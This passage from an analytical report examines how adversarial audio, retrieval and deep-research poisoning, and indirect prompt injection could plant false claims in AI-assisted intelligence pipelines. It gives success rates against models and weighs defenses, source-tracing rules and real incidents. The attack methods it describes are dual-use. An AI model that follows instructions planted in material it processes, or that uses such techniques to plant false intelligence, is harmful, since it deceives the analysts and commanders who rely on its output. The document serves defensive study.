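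The attack also worked through the air. Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested three of the models by playing the sounds in an office, a studio apartment and a car. They succeeded in 91.5% of attempts to add a phrase and 89.5% of attempts to replace the transcript. In a moving car, the rates fell to between 73% and 83%. One of the added phrases was "Next week's meeting is cancelled", and in a demonstration it then appeared in an automatic summary of the meeting.

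These results have three limits. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 10 to 20 centimeters from the recording laptop. All the speech was in English. The researchers also had to make a separate sound for each model, which required full access to that model.

The sounds, disguised as a phone notification or a car horn, didn't entirely fool people. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the naturalness of these sounds at 2.4 to 2.9, compared with 4.1 for genuine background noises.

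The translation study also tested attacks played through the air, but only with music, not with its altered speech. It found that speech translation models turn ordinary music into sentences, much as Whisper invents text for noise, and it used music generated to make the models output a chosen sentence. This worked about half the time when the music was played half a meter from a microphone or a phone.

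### From the caller's phone to the agency's model

A caller who wants to deceive a wiretap is holding the phone, so distance is not an obstacle, but the phone network is. It compresses speech by discarding parts of the sound that people hardly hear, and early attacks relied on those parts. *ADAGIO* (2018) found that MP3 compression and a compression method used by mobile phones largely removed changes to the audio that had not been designed to survive them.

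Liu, Wu and colleagues damaged their own altered recordings in several ways and counted how often the attacker's phrase still came out in English. This was at the middle noise limit:

| Damage to the altered recording | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 |
| Very faint random noise | 45 of 60 |
| Highest frequencies removed | 35 of 60 |
| MP3 compression | 27 of 60 |
| Lower sampling rate | 21 of 60 |
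| Coarser, 8-bit sound | 12 of 60 |

An ordinary phone line samples speech at an even lower rate than this test did, so the attack would probably be less effective over the phone.

Attackers can plan for compression, however. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) altered audio only in ways that a compression program treats as part of the speech and therefore keeps. They attacked three open language models that take in audio and answer questions about it or carry out requests. After moderate compression with Opus, a method common in internet calls, the models still gave the attacker's exact answer in 85.5% of attempts on average. A conventional attack that the researchers had also trained to survive Opus never exceeded 26%.

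The attack weakened as compression got heavier. In a test with banking calls, one model gave the attacker's answer 82% of the time without compression but 36% of the time at the lowest data rate. Mobile phone calls often use similar or lower rates, but with different compression methods, which the main tests did not include.

The best evidence from a real phone network comes from Abdullah and colleagues, who designed their attack for dissidents trying to evade mass surveillance of phone calls. The attack removes faint components of the speech instead of adding noise, and it requires no knowledge of the model. The altered speech still caused transcription errors after being sent to a phone over a commercial mobile network and the internet. People who listened by phone understood it about as well as normal speech. In one example, altering a single speech sound made the recognizer write "nope"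 for a whole sentence about a dark suit and greasy wash water.

But this attack could not control which words the system wrote. It garbles a transcript, which could hide a call from a keyword search, but it can't make the system write that Nasser is in Cairo.

The evidence on radio is indirect. As the table shows, even very faint noise made the translation attack succeed less often, and Liu, Innuganti and Yan's attack succeeded noticeably less often when short clicks overlapped with their sound. A bad military radio link has plenty of noise and clicks, so a planted sentence would probably not survive it, though Liu, Innuganti and Yan's results in a moving car make this less certain.

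An attacker's biggest obstacle is probably not knowing which model the system uses. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built an attack that takes the start of a spoken sentence, uses a language model to predict how it will continue, and generates noise to garble the rest. The attack raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6% on the model used to train it. The rate reached 19% on a closely related model but stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of normal on a small version of Whisper.

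Garbling attacks can transfer in the other direction. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes one prepared on Whisper that also caused errors in the two kinds of model Xie and colleagues used. *TransferBreaker* (2026) explains that a chosen sentence is harder to transfer because the model has to produce one particular and often long sequence of words, whereas any wrong output will do for garbling. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that found such transfers unlikely between real speech recognition systems, and Roh and colleagues' changes did not transfer between any of their three models.

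An agency weakens this protection if it uses an open model unchanged, because an attacker can download the same model and have full access to it, even without knowing that the agency uses it. An agency that trains its own model, or heavily retrains an open one on its own recordings, is harder to attack.

The attacker also has to guess the output language, but for a direct translation model this is fairly weak protection. When Liu, Wu and colleagues optimized their noise for English only, at the middle limit, it succeeded in 52 of 60 translations into English but in only 14 to 30 of 60 into each of five other languages. When they optimized it for English, Mandarin, German and French together, it succeeded in 53 of 60 translations into Italian and 55 of 60 into Spanish, though they had optimized for neither.

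The output language may matter more in a cascade, where the first model writes Arabic and the attacker needs an Arabic sentence that the next model will translate as intended. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not include Arabic or test a cascade. The spoken language can also matter. In Roh and colleagues' tests with job interviews, the attack on one model succeeded 84% of the time when the candidate spoke English, but 21% of the time when the candidate spoke Mandarin and the model had English instructions.

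### Defenses against an attacker who expects them

A defense that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it, because they can include it in their search. With *re-encoding*, for example, the agency compresses or otherwise slightly damages every recording before transcribing it, to try to destroy any planted sentence. The damage tests on the translation attack make this look promising, but Roh and colleagues' results show that an attacker who expects compression can largely overcome it unless the compression is heavy. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes filtering and compression as easy to use but not effective.

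Re-encoding also doesn't recover the original speech, so an agency could avoid the false sentence and still not know what the caller had said. In the damage tests, the translations remained very different from the original even when the attacker's phrase disappeared. Their highest average similarity to the original meaning was 0.14, where 1 is a match.

More elaborate defenses use a model to reconstruct clean speech from the altered recording. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested several of these against attackers who knew which one they faced. The task was to check whether a voice belonged to a particular person, not to transcribe speech. Under attack, the error rate was 69% with no defense, 53% with the worst defense, 42% with simple added noise, and 9% with the best defense. Combining two defenses did not beat the best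 single one. Reconstruction therefore seems worth testing for transcription, but an agency should ask for results against informed attackers before relying on it.

Detectors try to recognize an altered recording instead of repairing it. One method transcribes the whole recording and then only its first half. In normal speech the two transcripts agree up to the midpoint, but an attack often breaks that agreement. The method's developers reported a score of 0.936, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.527 against the attack by Abdullah and colleagues, which was not designed to avoid it.

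An agency could also look for the same sound in many recordings, as Liu, Innuganti and Yan suggest for their own attack. Their sound is reusable, so it would recur, but real notification tones recur too.

The most promising defense is to run two very different recognizers and compare their transcripts, because the attackers' main difficulty is that a sound made for one model often fails on another. In one demonstration, a voice assistant based on Whisper wrote the planted phrase "Give me a wrong answer", while Zoom's transcription of the same scene contained only the real question. This suggests that the attack did not work on Zoom's recognizer, although it is only one case. Liu, Innuganti and Yan take it as a sign that people wouldn't notice the sound, but it is weaker evidence for that.

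None of these results shows how well comparing two recognizers would work against an attacker who had copies of both. They could search for a sound that fools both at once, and the translation attack shows that one sound can work across four languages. Keeping the second recognizer secret would make this harder.

Ordinary errors are a more immediate problem. On a bad line or in an unfamiliar dialect, two recognizers often disagree without any attack, so an agency can't treat every difference as suspicious. It could raise an alarm only when one transcript contains a whole sentence with no counterpart in the other, but it would then miss an attack that changes only a name.

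### A staged conversation

Someone who knows an agency is listening can plant a false sentence much more easily by saying it than by crafting audio. He doesn't need a copy of the agency's model, the phone network is designed to carry speech, and any good recognizer will transcribe what he says. Re-encoding the audio won't remove the lie, and a second recognizer will transcribe the same words.

Crafted audio gives an attacker an extra advantage when he wants to put words into a call between other people, who won't say them for him, or when he wants a friend to hear a real instruction while the software writes something else. Garbling the transcript is often enough for the second purpose, and it is the only one of these attacks that researchers have shown working over a real mobile network.

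Staging a conversation is a more practical way to plant a false sentence in one's own call than crafting audio to fool the transcription system. It is also harder to expose, because a linguist who plays the recording will hear the same words that appear in the transcript. With crafted audio, the linguist will usually hear what the caller really said.

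## Can one input distort the finished report?

A false sentence in an accurate transcript can change a finished report, but only if it gets through every later stage. Suppose a caller knows about the wiretap and says, "Karim Nasser is in Cairo until Friday," when Nasser is at home. If the caller had planted the sentence with crafted audio instead, the transcript would contain the same words, and the later stages would treat them the same way.

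Five things then have to happen before a commander reads that Nasser is in Cairo. The odds below are invented too.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The agency collects the call | 50% |
| Triage judges the call relevant | 30% |
| Extraction software records the claim | 80% |
| The summarizer includes the claim | 50% |
| A reviewer passes the claim | 50% |

0.50 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.03

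The sentence has a 3% chance of reaching the report. Multiplying the figures for each step is safer here than it was for the accuracy of a whole chain, because each figure already assumes the sentence got through the earlier steps.

A 3% chance looks small, but the caller can try again. If he makes 50 such calls and their fates are independent, at least one will probably succeed:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

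Real attempts are not independent, because they face the same obstacles. If all 50 calls come from one phone, the agency either taps that phone and collects them all, or doesn't and collects none. If the calls all concern one subject, triage may also treat them alike.

| What the 50 calls have in common | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| The same phone | 48% |
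| The same phone and the same subject | 15% |
| The same outcome at every step | 3% |

Repetition therefore helps the caller much less than choosing the right phone and subject. If he knows that the agency taps his phone and follows Nasser's movements, the first two steps are almost certain, and a single call has a 20% chance. The calls can also affect each other, since a reviewer will distrust the rest after catching one lie, but may otherwise take the next call as confirmation.

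### One document among millions

Nobody has published odds like these for an agency's own chain. The nearest measurements come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection for the passages, often five or ten, that best match a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. A planted document has to come up in the search and then affect the model's answer. These two steps roughly correspond to the relevance and summary steps above.

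*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) planted one document for each of 6,980 questions in a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The planted document ranked in the top ten search results for 81.3% of the questions, and the model's output supported the planted answer for 54.8%. The collection's size gave little protection because the software ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and a document written for that question matches it better than almost any other passage.

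Qian's conditions favored the attacker because the main language model was Llama 2, which is now very old, and Qian had full access to the search model while preparing the documents. The planted documents still reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on average against search models that the attack had not used. The strongest combination of defenses cut the share of changed answers to 21.3%.

Some higher success rates come from much easier tests. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, using three well-known sets of questions. But they searched only a small part of each collection:

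| Question set | Passages in the full collection | Genuine passages searched | Planted documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 115 to 127 | 100 | 86% to 91% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 200 | 100 | 74% to 80% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 9,139 | 100 | 61% to 63% |

In the first test, almost half of the documents were planted, so the 91% doesn't predict the success rate against an agency with millions of files. The last row is more informative because Qian used the full MS MARCO collection, which is about a thousand times larger, and still changed 54.8% of the answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods and models. It suggests that a large archive makes this kind of attack less effective but doesn't prevent it.

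### Reports built from many searches

*Deep-research agents* are programs that plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations, so their output resembles a finished report more than a one-line answer does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three of them. They added as few as 12 or 13 words to the text of a single web page, promoting a name of their choice, in one case a restaurant in Austin that does not exist. (They changed the text on its way to the software and left the real page alone.)

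The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of the runs on its topic. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the planted name. Multiplying the two ranges implies that the name reached the report in between 22% and 39% of all runs on the topic. On 460 questions about high-risk medical supplements, adapted from real online forums, the agents recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues did not need to know how users would phrase their questions, because the agents kept returning to the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions about a group of products. An agency may depend just as heavily on a handful of phones for what it knows about a town. Anyone who uses one of those phones could then influence the agency's answers to many questions.

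In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, counting only reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that merely mentioned it. Across 100 research tasks, one misleading document raised the share of such reports from 0% to 54.7%, averaged over the systems they tested.

Adding more documents raised the share only slightly. If each had worked independently, a second one would have raised it to about 79%. A system that resists one document tends to resist others making the same claim, so the experiment reproduces the caller's problem with his 50 calls.

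The document's place in the search results also had little effect, but its timing mattered. Systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they had the document from the start and in 44.2% when they received it during the search. The rate was much higher when it arrived just before they wrote the report. An intercept that arrives shortly before a deadline may be dangerous for the same reason, since the system has little time to compare it with anything else.

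The models could identify a false claim when checking it was their only task, but often failed when the claim was one item in a long investigation. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, each equipped with a search engine, had all classed as misleading. Three of those five models then ran the research systems that adopted the false conclusions. Telling the systems to verify evidence, or having a model check the finished report claim by claim, reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

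### Instructions in the material

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in the material that a language model processes. Unlike a false claim, it does not need to be believable to work. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material as one stream of text, and it can follow a sentence in the material as if it came from the operator. That sentence can be in a document's caption or in tiny print that an analyst never looks at, or someone can say it aloud during a call.

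The earlier stages give little protection. A good speech recognizer will transcribe a spoken instruction faithfully, and a good translator will put it into clear English for the summarizer, so improving these models helps the instruction arrive intact. If the translator is a general language model, it may follow the instruction instead of translating it.

Hiding a call this way is easier than planting a claim. A planted claim has to pass all five steps, but a call disappears from the report if any one step drops it. The reviewer also has nothing to check when a call is missing. But a linguist who happens to play the recording will hear a caller talking to a machine, which is much more suspicious than an ordinary lie.

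*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five kinds of planted passage on eight language models, adding one short document to the collection each time. One kind was worded like an instruction. It put the wrong answer into 91% to 99% of GPT-5.2's responses, depending on the question set, and into 53% to 57% of responses from the newer GPT-5.5. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the test counted any response that contained the wrong answer, even if the response rejected it.

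Prompting GPT-5.2 to be skeptical of the retrieved passages cut its rate to between 14% and 23%. This warning helped far more here than with the noisy Korean transcripts, probably because a model can disregard a suspicious passage but can't restore a lost word.

None of these experiments passed the planted text through speech recognition or translation first. A bad phone connection might garble an instruction so much that it no longer works, though a model can often interpret a sentence correctly despite a few wrong words.

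### New and alarming claims

GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to a passage that presented the wrong answer as recent news and the right one as out of date, which worked on 69% to 91% of questions. A passage that described the right answer as a mistake worked on only 31% to 44%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its training to reject a claim about a settled fact, but not to check whether something has changed since then.

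This is a problem for intelligence work, which is largely about changes. "Nasser has gone to Cairo" is an ordinary update, and no model learned from its training data where Nasser is this week. The laboratory questions had public answers, so the models had learned at least some information to check the planted text against. One defense, which has the model compare the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, cut the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less. It would be of little use for a private delivery of pipes, which the training data would not cover.

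None of these experiments varied how alarming a claim was, so the effect of alarm has to be estimated from how triage works. Agencies build triage to find threats. Suppose the caller says that Nasser is hiding rockets at the clinic, and this raises the claim's chance of getting through triage and summarization to 90% at each step. Its chance of reaching the report rises from 3% to 16%. Alarm may also make the reviewer more careful. If the reviewer passes only a quarter of such claims instead of half, the chance is 8%, still well above the 3% for the dull lie about Cairo.

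A reviewer may not look closely at the claim. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a report can contain dozens of citations, a reader is unlikely to check any particular one, and a false claim gains credibility from the correct citations around it. If one of 40 citations is bad, a reader who checks three at random has a 7.5% chance of picking it. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on them even when they know the model is wrong.

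### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN broke the story in September. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that the intelligence report "immediately set off alarm bells".

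*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which then circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

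Commanders treated it as one. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

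CNN had four anonymous sources. It could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The many other articles about the case retell CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

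At least one outlet also changed CNN's account. In CNN's version, officials examined a report by a special operations analyst and found the analyst's error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst with discovering that somebody had used AI.

None of these accounts reports deception. Nobody seems to have planted anything in the manifest or the intercepts, and the chatbot apparently made the mistake by itself. The accounts don't describe a chain of speech recognition and translation either, although the signals intelligence may have gone through one. The case is therefore evidence only about the last steps, where one wrong conclusion got past the analyst, was formatted as a finished product and set forces in motion.

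It also gives some support to both guesses about alarm. The nuclear claim got immediate attention, and the danger of boarding a Chinese ship probably prompted the late check. A false report about a truckload of pipes might never have been rechecked. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services share no standard guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

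### Which subjects are exposed?

Agencies rarely depend on a single input, which is a reason to worry less about any one of them. If 20 people on different phones discuss a destroyed bridge, one caller who says it is still standing won't convince anybody. Suppose an agency reports Nasser's trip only if a second source supports it, such as a passenger list. If the planted call has a 20% chance of getting through and the list has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing his name, the false claim has a 1% chance of reaching the report. To improve those odds, the caller would have to corrupt the passenger list too.

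This argument is strong, but it depends on someone or something comparing the sources. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models a planted passage, first alone and then with up to 19 genuine ones. The attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% with Mistral 7B and fell from 86% to 83% with Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the genuine passages may not have contained the right answer, but adding more text alone did almost nothing to reduce the false claim's effect.

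The same models did far better when software divided the passages into groups, got an answer from each group and combined the answers by voting. On the same questions, this cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 17% for Mistral and from 88% to 18% for Llama. An agency can use this method when it has plenty of reporting on a subject, but not when all it has is one call.

Agencies can't avoid subjects that only one source covers, because a single call may be the only warning of something important. A rule against single-source reporting would keep out many lies, but also true warnings that nobody could confirm in time. Urgency makes the problem worse, because the reviewer has to choose between waiting for a second source and forwarding the first report unconfirmed.

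Human analysts had the same weakness long before they used language models, as the Curveball and Gulf of Tonkin cases show. Automation makes it easier to repeat an attempt at deception, and it can put a claim into a report after fewer people have read it. It could also make claims easier to check, because software can compare a new claim with transcripts of thousands of earlier calls that no analyst has time to reread.

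One input can distort a finished report if the agency already collects from that source, follows the subject and has no independent information to check the claim against. The claim must also get past a reviewer who doesn't check the original, which is most likely when a decision is hours away. In the invented case, the lie about Cairo would meet these conditions if the tapped phone were the agency's only source on Nasser and a commander wanted to know by evening where he was. If a second tapped phone picked up Nasser's wife calling him in for dinner, that would probably be enough to expose the lie.

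## Where is the link back to the source lost?

A reviewer who doubts a sentence in a finished report can check it only by going back to the recording behind it. In a plain cascade, each stage passes on less of the information needed to do that. Six minutes into another invented call, on 4 May 2026, a man says in Arabic, "My cousin thinks Nasser hid the pipes in the clinic." The Arabic word for pipes can also mean tubes, and the translation model picks "tubes".

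| Handoff | What disappears | What an analyst can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Recording to transcript | The position in the audio, the model version and its confidence | Whether the caller clearly said "Nasser" |
| Transcript to translation | The Arabic wording | Whether the tubes are plumbing |
| Translation to database entry | "My cousin thinks" | Whose claim it is, and how sure he was |
| Database entry to summary | The date of the call | Whether the claim is still current |
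| Summary to finished report | Which summaries came from the same call | How many sources there are |

Most of this information is easy to keep. Speech recognizers can usually output a time and a score for each word, and every model has a version number. But the next model needs only the text, so a chain that passes on nothing else will still run.

If an agency learns in July that one version of its recognizer often wrote "Nasr" for "Nasser", it needs the version number to find every transcript that version produced. Dates are easy to confuse because a claim has several: the day somebody spoke, the day software processed the call and the day an analyst published the claim. If the agency summarizes the May call again in July and keeps only the newest date, a rumor from May will look new.

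### One call, three confirmations

Three offices write about the remark:

- 5 May: the agency's daily summary has "Nasser hid tubes at clinic."
- 8 May: a regional office, working from that summary, writes "Possible launch tubes stored at clinic."
- 12 May: an allied service that received the translation sends back its own report, "Local dealer using health facility to conceal weapon parts."

In June, an analyst asks a language model whether Nasser is hiding weapons at the clinic. The model finds three reports, each from a different office and date, with almost no shared wording, and counts them as three confirmations.

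Suppose the analyst had put the chance at 10% before the call, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that such a remark is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

One source: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a chance of 31%

Three sources: 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a chance of 88%

The right answer is 31%. In the vocabulary that US agencies have to use, copying has turned "unlikely" into "very likely".

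Software that looks for duplicate text would miss the connection because the wording is different. Software that treated all reports about Nasser and the clinic as one would wrongly combine reports from independent sources. If two unconnected callers had made the claim, the right figure would be 64%.

Even separate recordings can share an origin. Two callers may have heard the same rumor from the same person, or one speech recognizer may have got the same name wrong on both calls. A record of which call each report came from shows when reports are copies, and a record of the model version can alert analysts to a possible shared error, but neither would reveal that both callers were repeating one rumor. The problem is not new. The American claim that Iraq had mobile weapons plants relied mainly on one man, codenamed Curveball.

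### What Directives 203 and 206 require

In January 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued two directives that set the rules for sources and uncertainty. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever a report cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The note must give the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the source. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its age, possible deception or technical aspects of how the agency collected it.

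Analysts should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. For an analyst who doesn't know Arabic, that is arguably the English translation, so a correct endnote may cite a text two stages removed from the recording. The endnote must include a page number if there is one, but it doesn't have to include a position in an audio file.

The directive would help only a little with the three reports about the clinic. It strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a statement of which sources meaningfully corroborate each other. Each report also has its own identifier, so three endnotes would still look like three sources.

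A bigger limitation is that Directive 206 covers only designated analytic products that an agency sends to outside readers. It generally doesn't cover internal transcripts, database entries or alerts, so the rules take effect after most of the losses in the table have happened. In a crisis, an agency can also send out a report without its sources and reissue it with them up to 30 days later, by which time a military operation may be over.

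Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. They may not state a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning are. A report on the invented case could read: "Nasser is unlikely to be hiding weapons at the clinic. Our confidence is low because we have only one secondhand remark, in machine translation." The directive also requires analysts to separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, so the report should make clear that "tubes" came from the translation and "launch tubes" was the regional office's guess.

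The 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, and agencies used the term inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. Automation could cause further confusion if readers mistake an entity linking score, such as 0.91, for a likelihood or a confidence level.

### Should a report have an AI label?

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients of intelligence data, for example through a watermark, if AI produced or substantially influenced it. Agencies can skip the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. They must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives them a lot of leeway with old systems. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard tells analysts how to cite AI-generated reporting and AI services when they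 work with public and commercial data.

Directive 505 was more than a year old when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated, but it may not have applied. It covers the intelligence community, which doesn't include every military command. It also largely exempts free public chatbots that agencies use unmodified, and the analyst may have used one.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4615, would go further for intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Labels would have to name the AI system, its task and a person to contact, and stay visible to everyone who later handles the data. For other intelligence, the bill calls only for a study of whether agencies should identify AI-generated information and how to preserve it. It would also write Directive 203's standards into law and require most reports to include a section on sources and uncertainty. Reports under 300 words and those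 for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. An automated alert about the clinic would be well under 300 words. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended in August that the bill pass.

The general standards of PHIA (2025), the British government's head office for intelligence assessment, require analysts to reference their reports fully so that others can audit them.

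A reader can't tell from a label such as "AI was used" what to do about it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for the British government in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study from CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute. They gathered the views of 30 analysts, officials and others in interviews and focus groups, then gave 16 senior officials a simulated election security crisis with invented output from an AI classifier. The officials examined AI-based intelligence much more critically than they usually would other sources, and wanted ordinary intelligence to corroborate it. Their technical knowledge varied widely. One said, "I know so little about AI," and did not feel confident enough to decide.

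Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend simplifying the technical details in steps. An analyst would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combine those into one rating. That rating would influence the wording of the final judgment. Most participants thought the final report usually needed to say only that AI had played a part, and the researchers advise against labeling every minor use.

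This makes sense for a minister with ten minutes to read. But in the clinic case, one rating would combine a doubtful surname, an ambiguous word and a cousin's opinion, each of which needs a different check. The study proposes offering technical detail on request, perhaps in an annex, but this works only if the earlier stages have kept the detail.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The findings reported so far are evidence about databases and the people who maintain them, not about language model errors.

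The school building had once been part of the military base next to it. Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026). An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

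Three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If their account is right, the missing link was only part of the failure, because somebody knew the records were old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

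The dispute over AI's role began within days. Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked how far the military had relied on AI. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought the base was probably on a list of targets that staff had compiled over decades, and that AI might have prevented the mistake, since even a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

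The evidence so far favors the human explanation, because the wrong entry was older than the tools. It doesn't settle whether the speed of AI-assisted planning left people too little time to check the entry. The Pentagon's investigation might settle that, but it may not be published soon. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that in October advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff it would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest.

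The death tolls differ, partly because some count only children. The Decoder gives an estimated 120 children, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives more than 100 schoolchildren. For all victims, Albergotti gives more than 150, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* at least 165, and AP's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* over 165. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more, according to Samaa TV's *US probe finds targeting mistake behind Iran school strike*. The two figures of about 165 may come from the same count, in which case they don't confirm each other.

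### Identifiers, audio links and recalls

The basic remedy is an identifier that stays with each statement. The recognizer numbers every utterance, and each later stage stores the numbers of the utterances it worked from. In the invented case, the record might look like this:

- origin: call 4417, 4 May 2026, from 6:12 to 6:16
- transcript: recognizer version 3.2, confidence 0.71, with the Arabic sentence
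- translation: translator version 5.0, "tubes" (alternative: "pipes")
- attribution: the caller, citing his cousin's opinion

Software that processes the three reports can now trace each one back to call 4417 and count them as one source. The link is most likely to be lost in the ally's report, because the ally also has to keep the call number.

The same record lets an analyst click on a sentence in a summary and hear the four seconds of audio it came from. Officers using the Israeli profiles had to take an extra step to hear a call. Because Arabic and English order their words differently, linking to a whole utterance is safer than linking to a single word.

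A system can link a summary to its source in two ways. It can record which utterances it gave the summarizer, which is reliable but can be imprecise, so if the summarizer received the whole call, the link leads to the whole call. Or the summarizer can cite utterances itself, which is more precise but may be wrong. An official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues thought language models would have to cite sources accurately before analysts could use them to verify anything.

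A test of generated citations needs two measures, *precision* and *recall*. Suppose a summary has ten sentences and twelve citations. If nine of the citations support their sentences, precision is 75%. If eight of the ten sentences are fully supported by their citations, recall is 80%. Precision alone is not enough because a summarizer could raise it by citing sources only for its safest sentences. A simple program can confirm that utterance 31 exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the sentence. A judge that sees only the English would accept "tubes" because it can't compare the word with the original.

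Identifiers also make it possible to withdraw everything derived from a bad item. The software finds all the entries and summaries that list call 4417 as their origin, then everything that lists those, and so on. It should mark them for review instead of deleting them, because a report may have other support. S. 4615 would have the intelligence director consider a related procedure, in which an agency would warn another about material changes to data that the other's AI agents depend on.

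Minab shows that corrections need the same route. The 2019 note withdrew nothing, but it should have reached every record about that building.

### What secrecy and cost prevent

Many readers of a finished report are not allowed to hear the recording. Under Directive 206, an endnote can't be more secret than the text it supports, so analysts leave out details. They may also have to remove sources from versions for readers with lower clearance. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) encourages such versions because more people can use them. Some people who act on a report may therefore be among those with the least access to its evidence.

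An identifier can solve part of this problem. Directive 206 treats the intelligence community's standard identifiers as unclassified and lets them remain when everything else in the endnote is removed. If reports also kept the identifier of the original call, a reader could see that three reports shared one source without learning what the source was. Some agencies would probably object even to this, because anyone who grouped reports by identifier could start to guess which phone the agency was tapping.

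If an AI model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, Directive 505 by default gives all of the model's output the highest classification of any of that data. A summary of a public radio broadcast could therefore be marked top secret, although staff can apply a different marking where the rules allow it.

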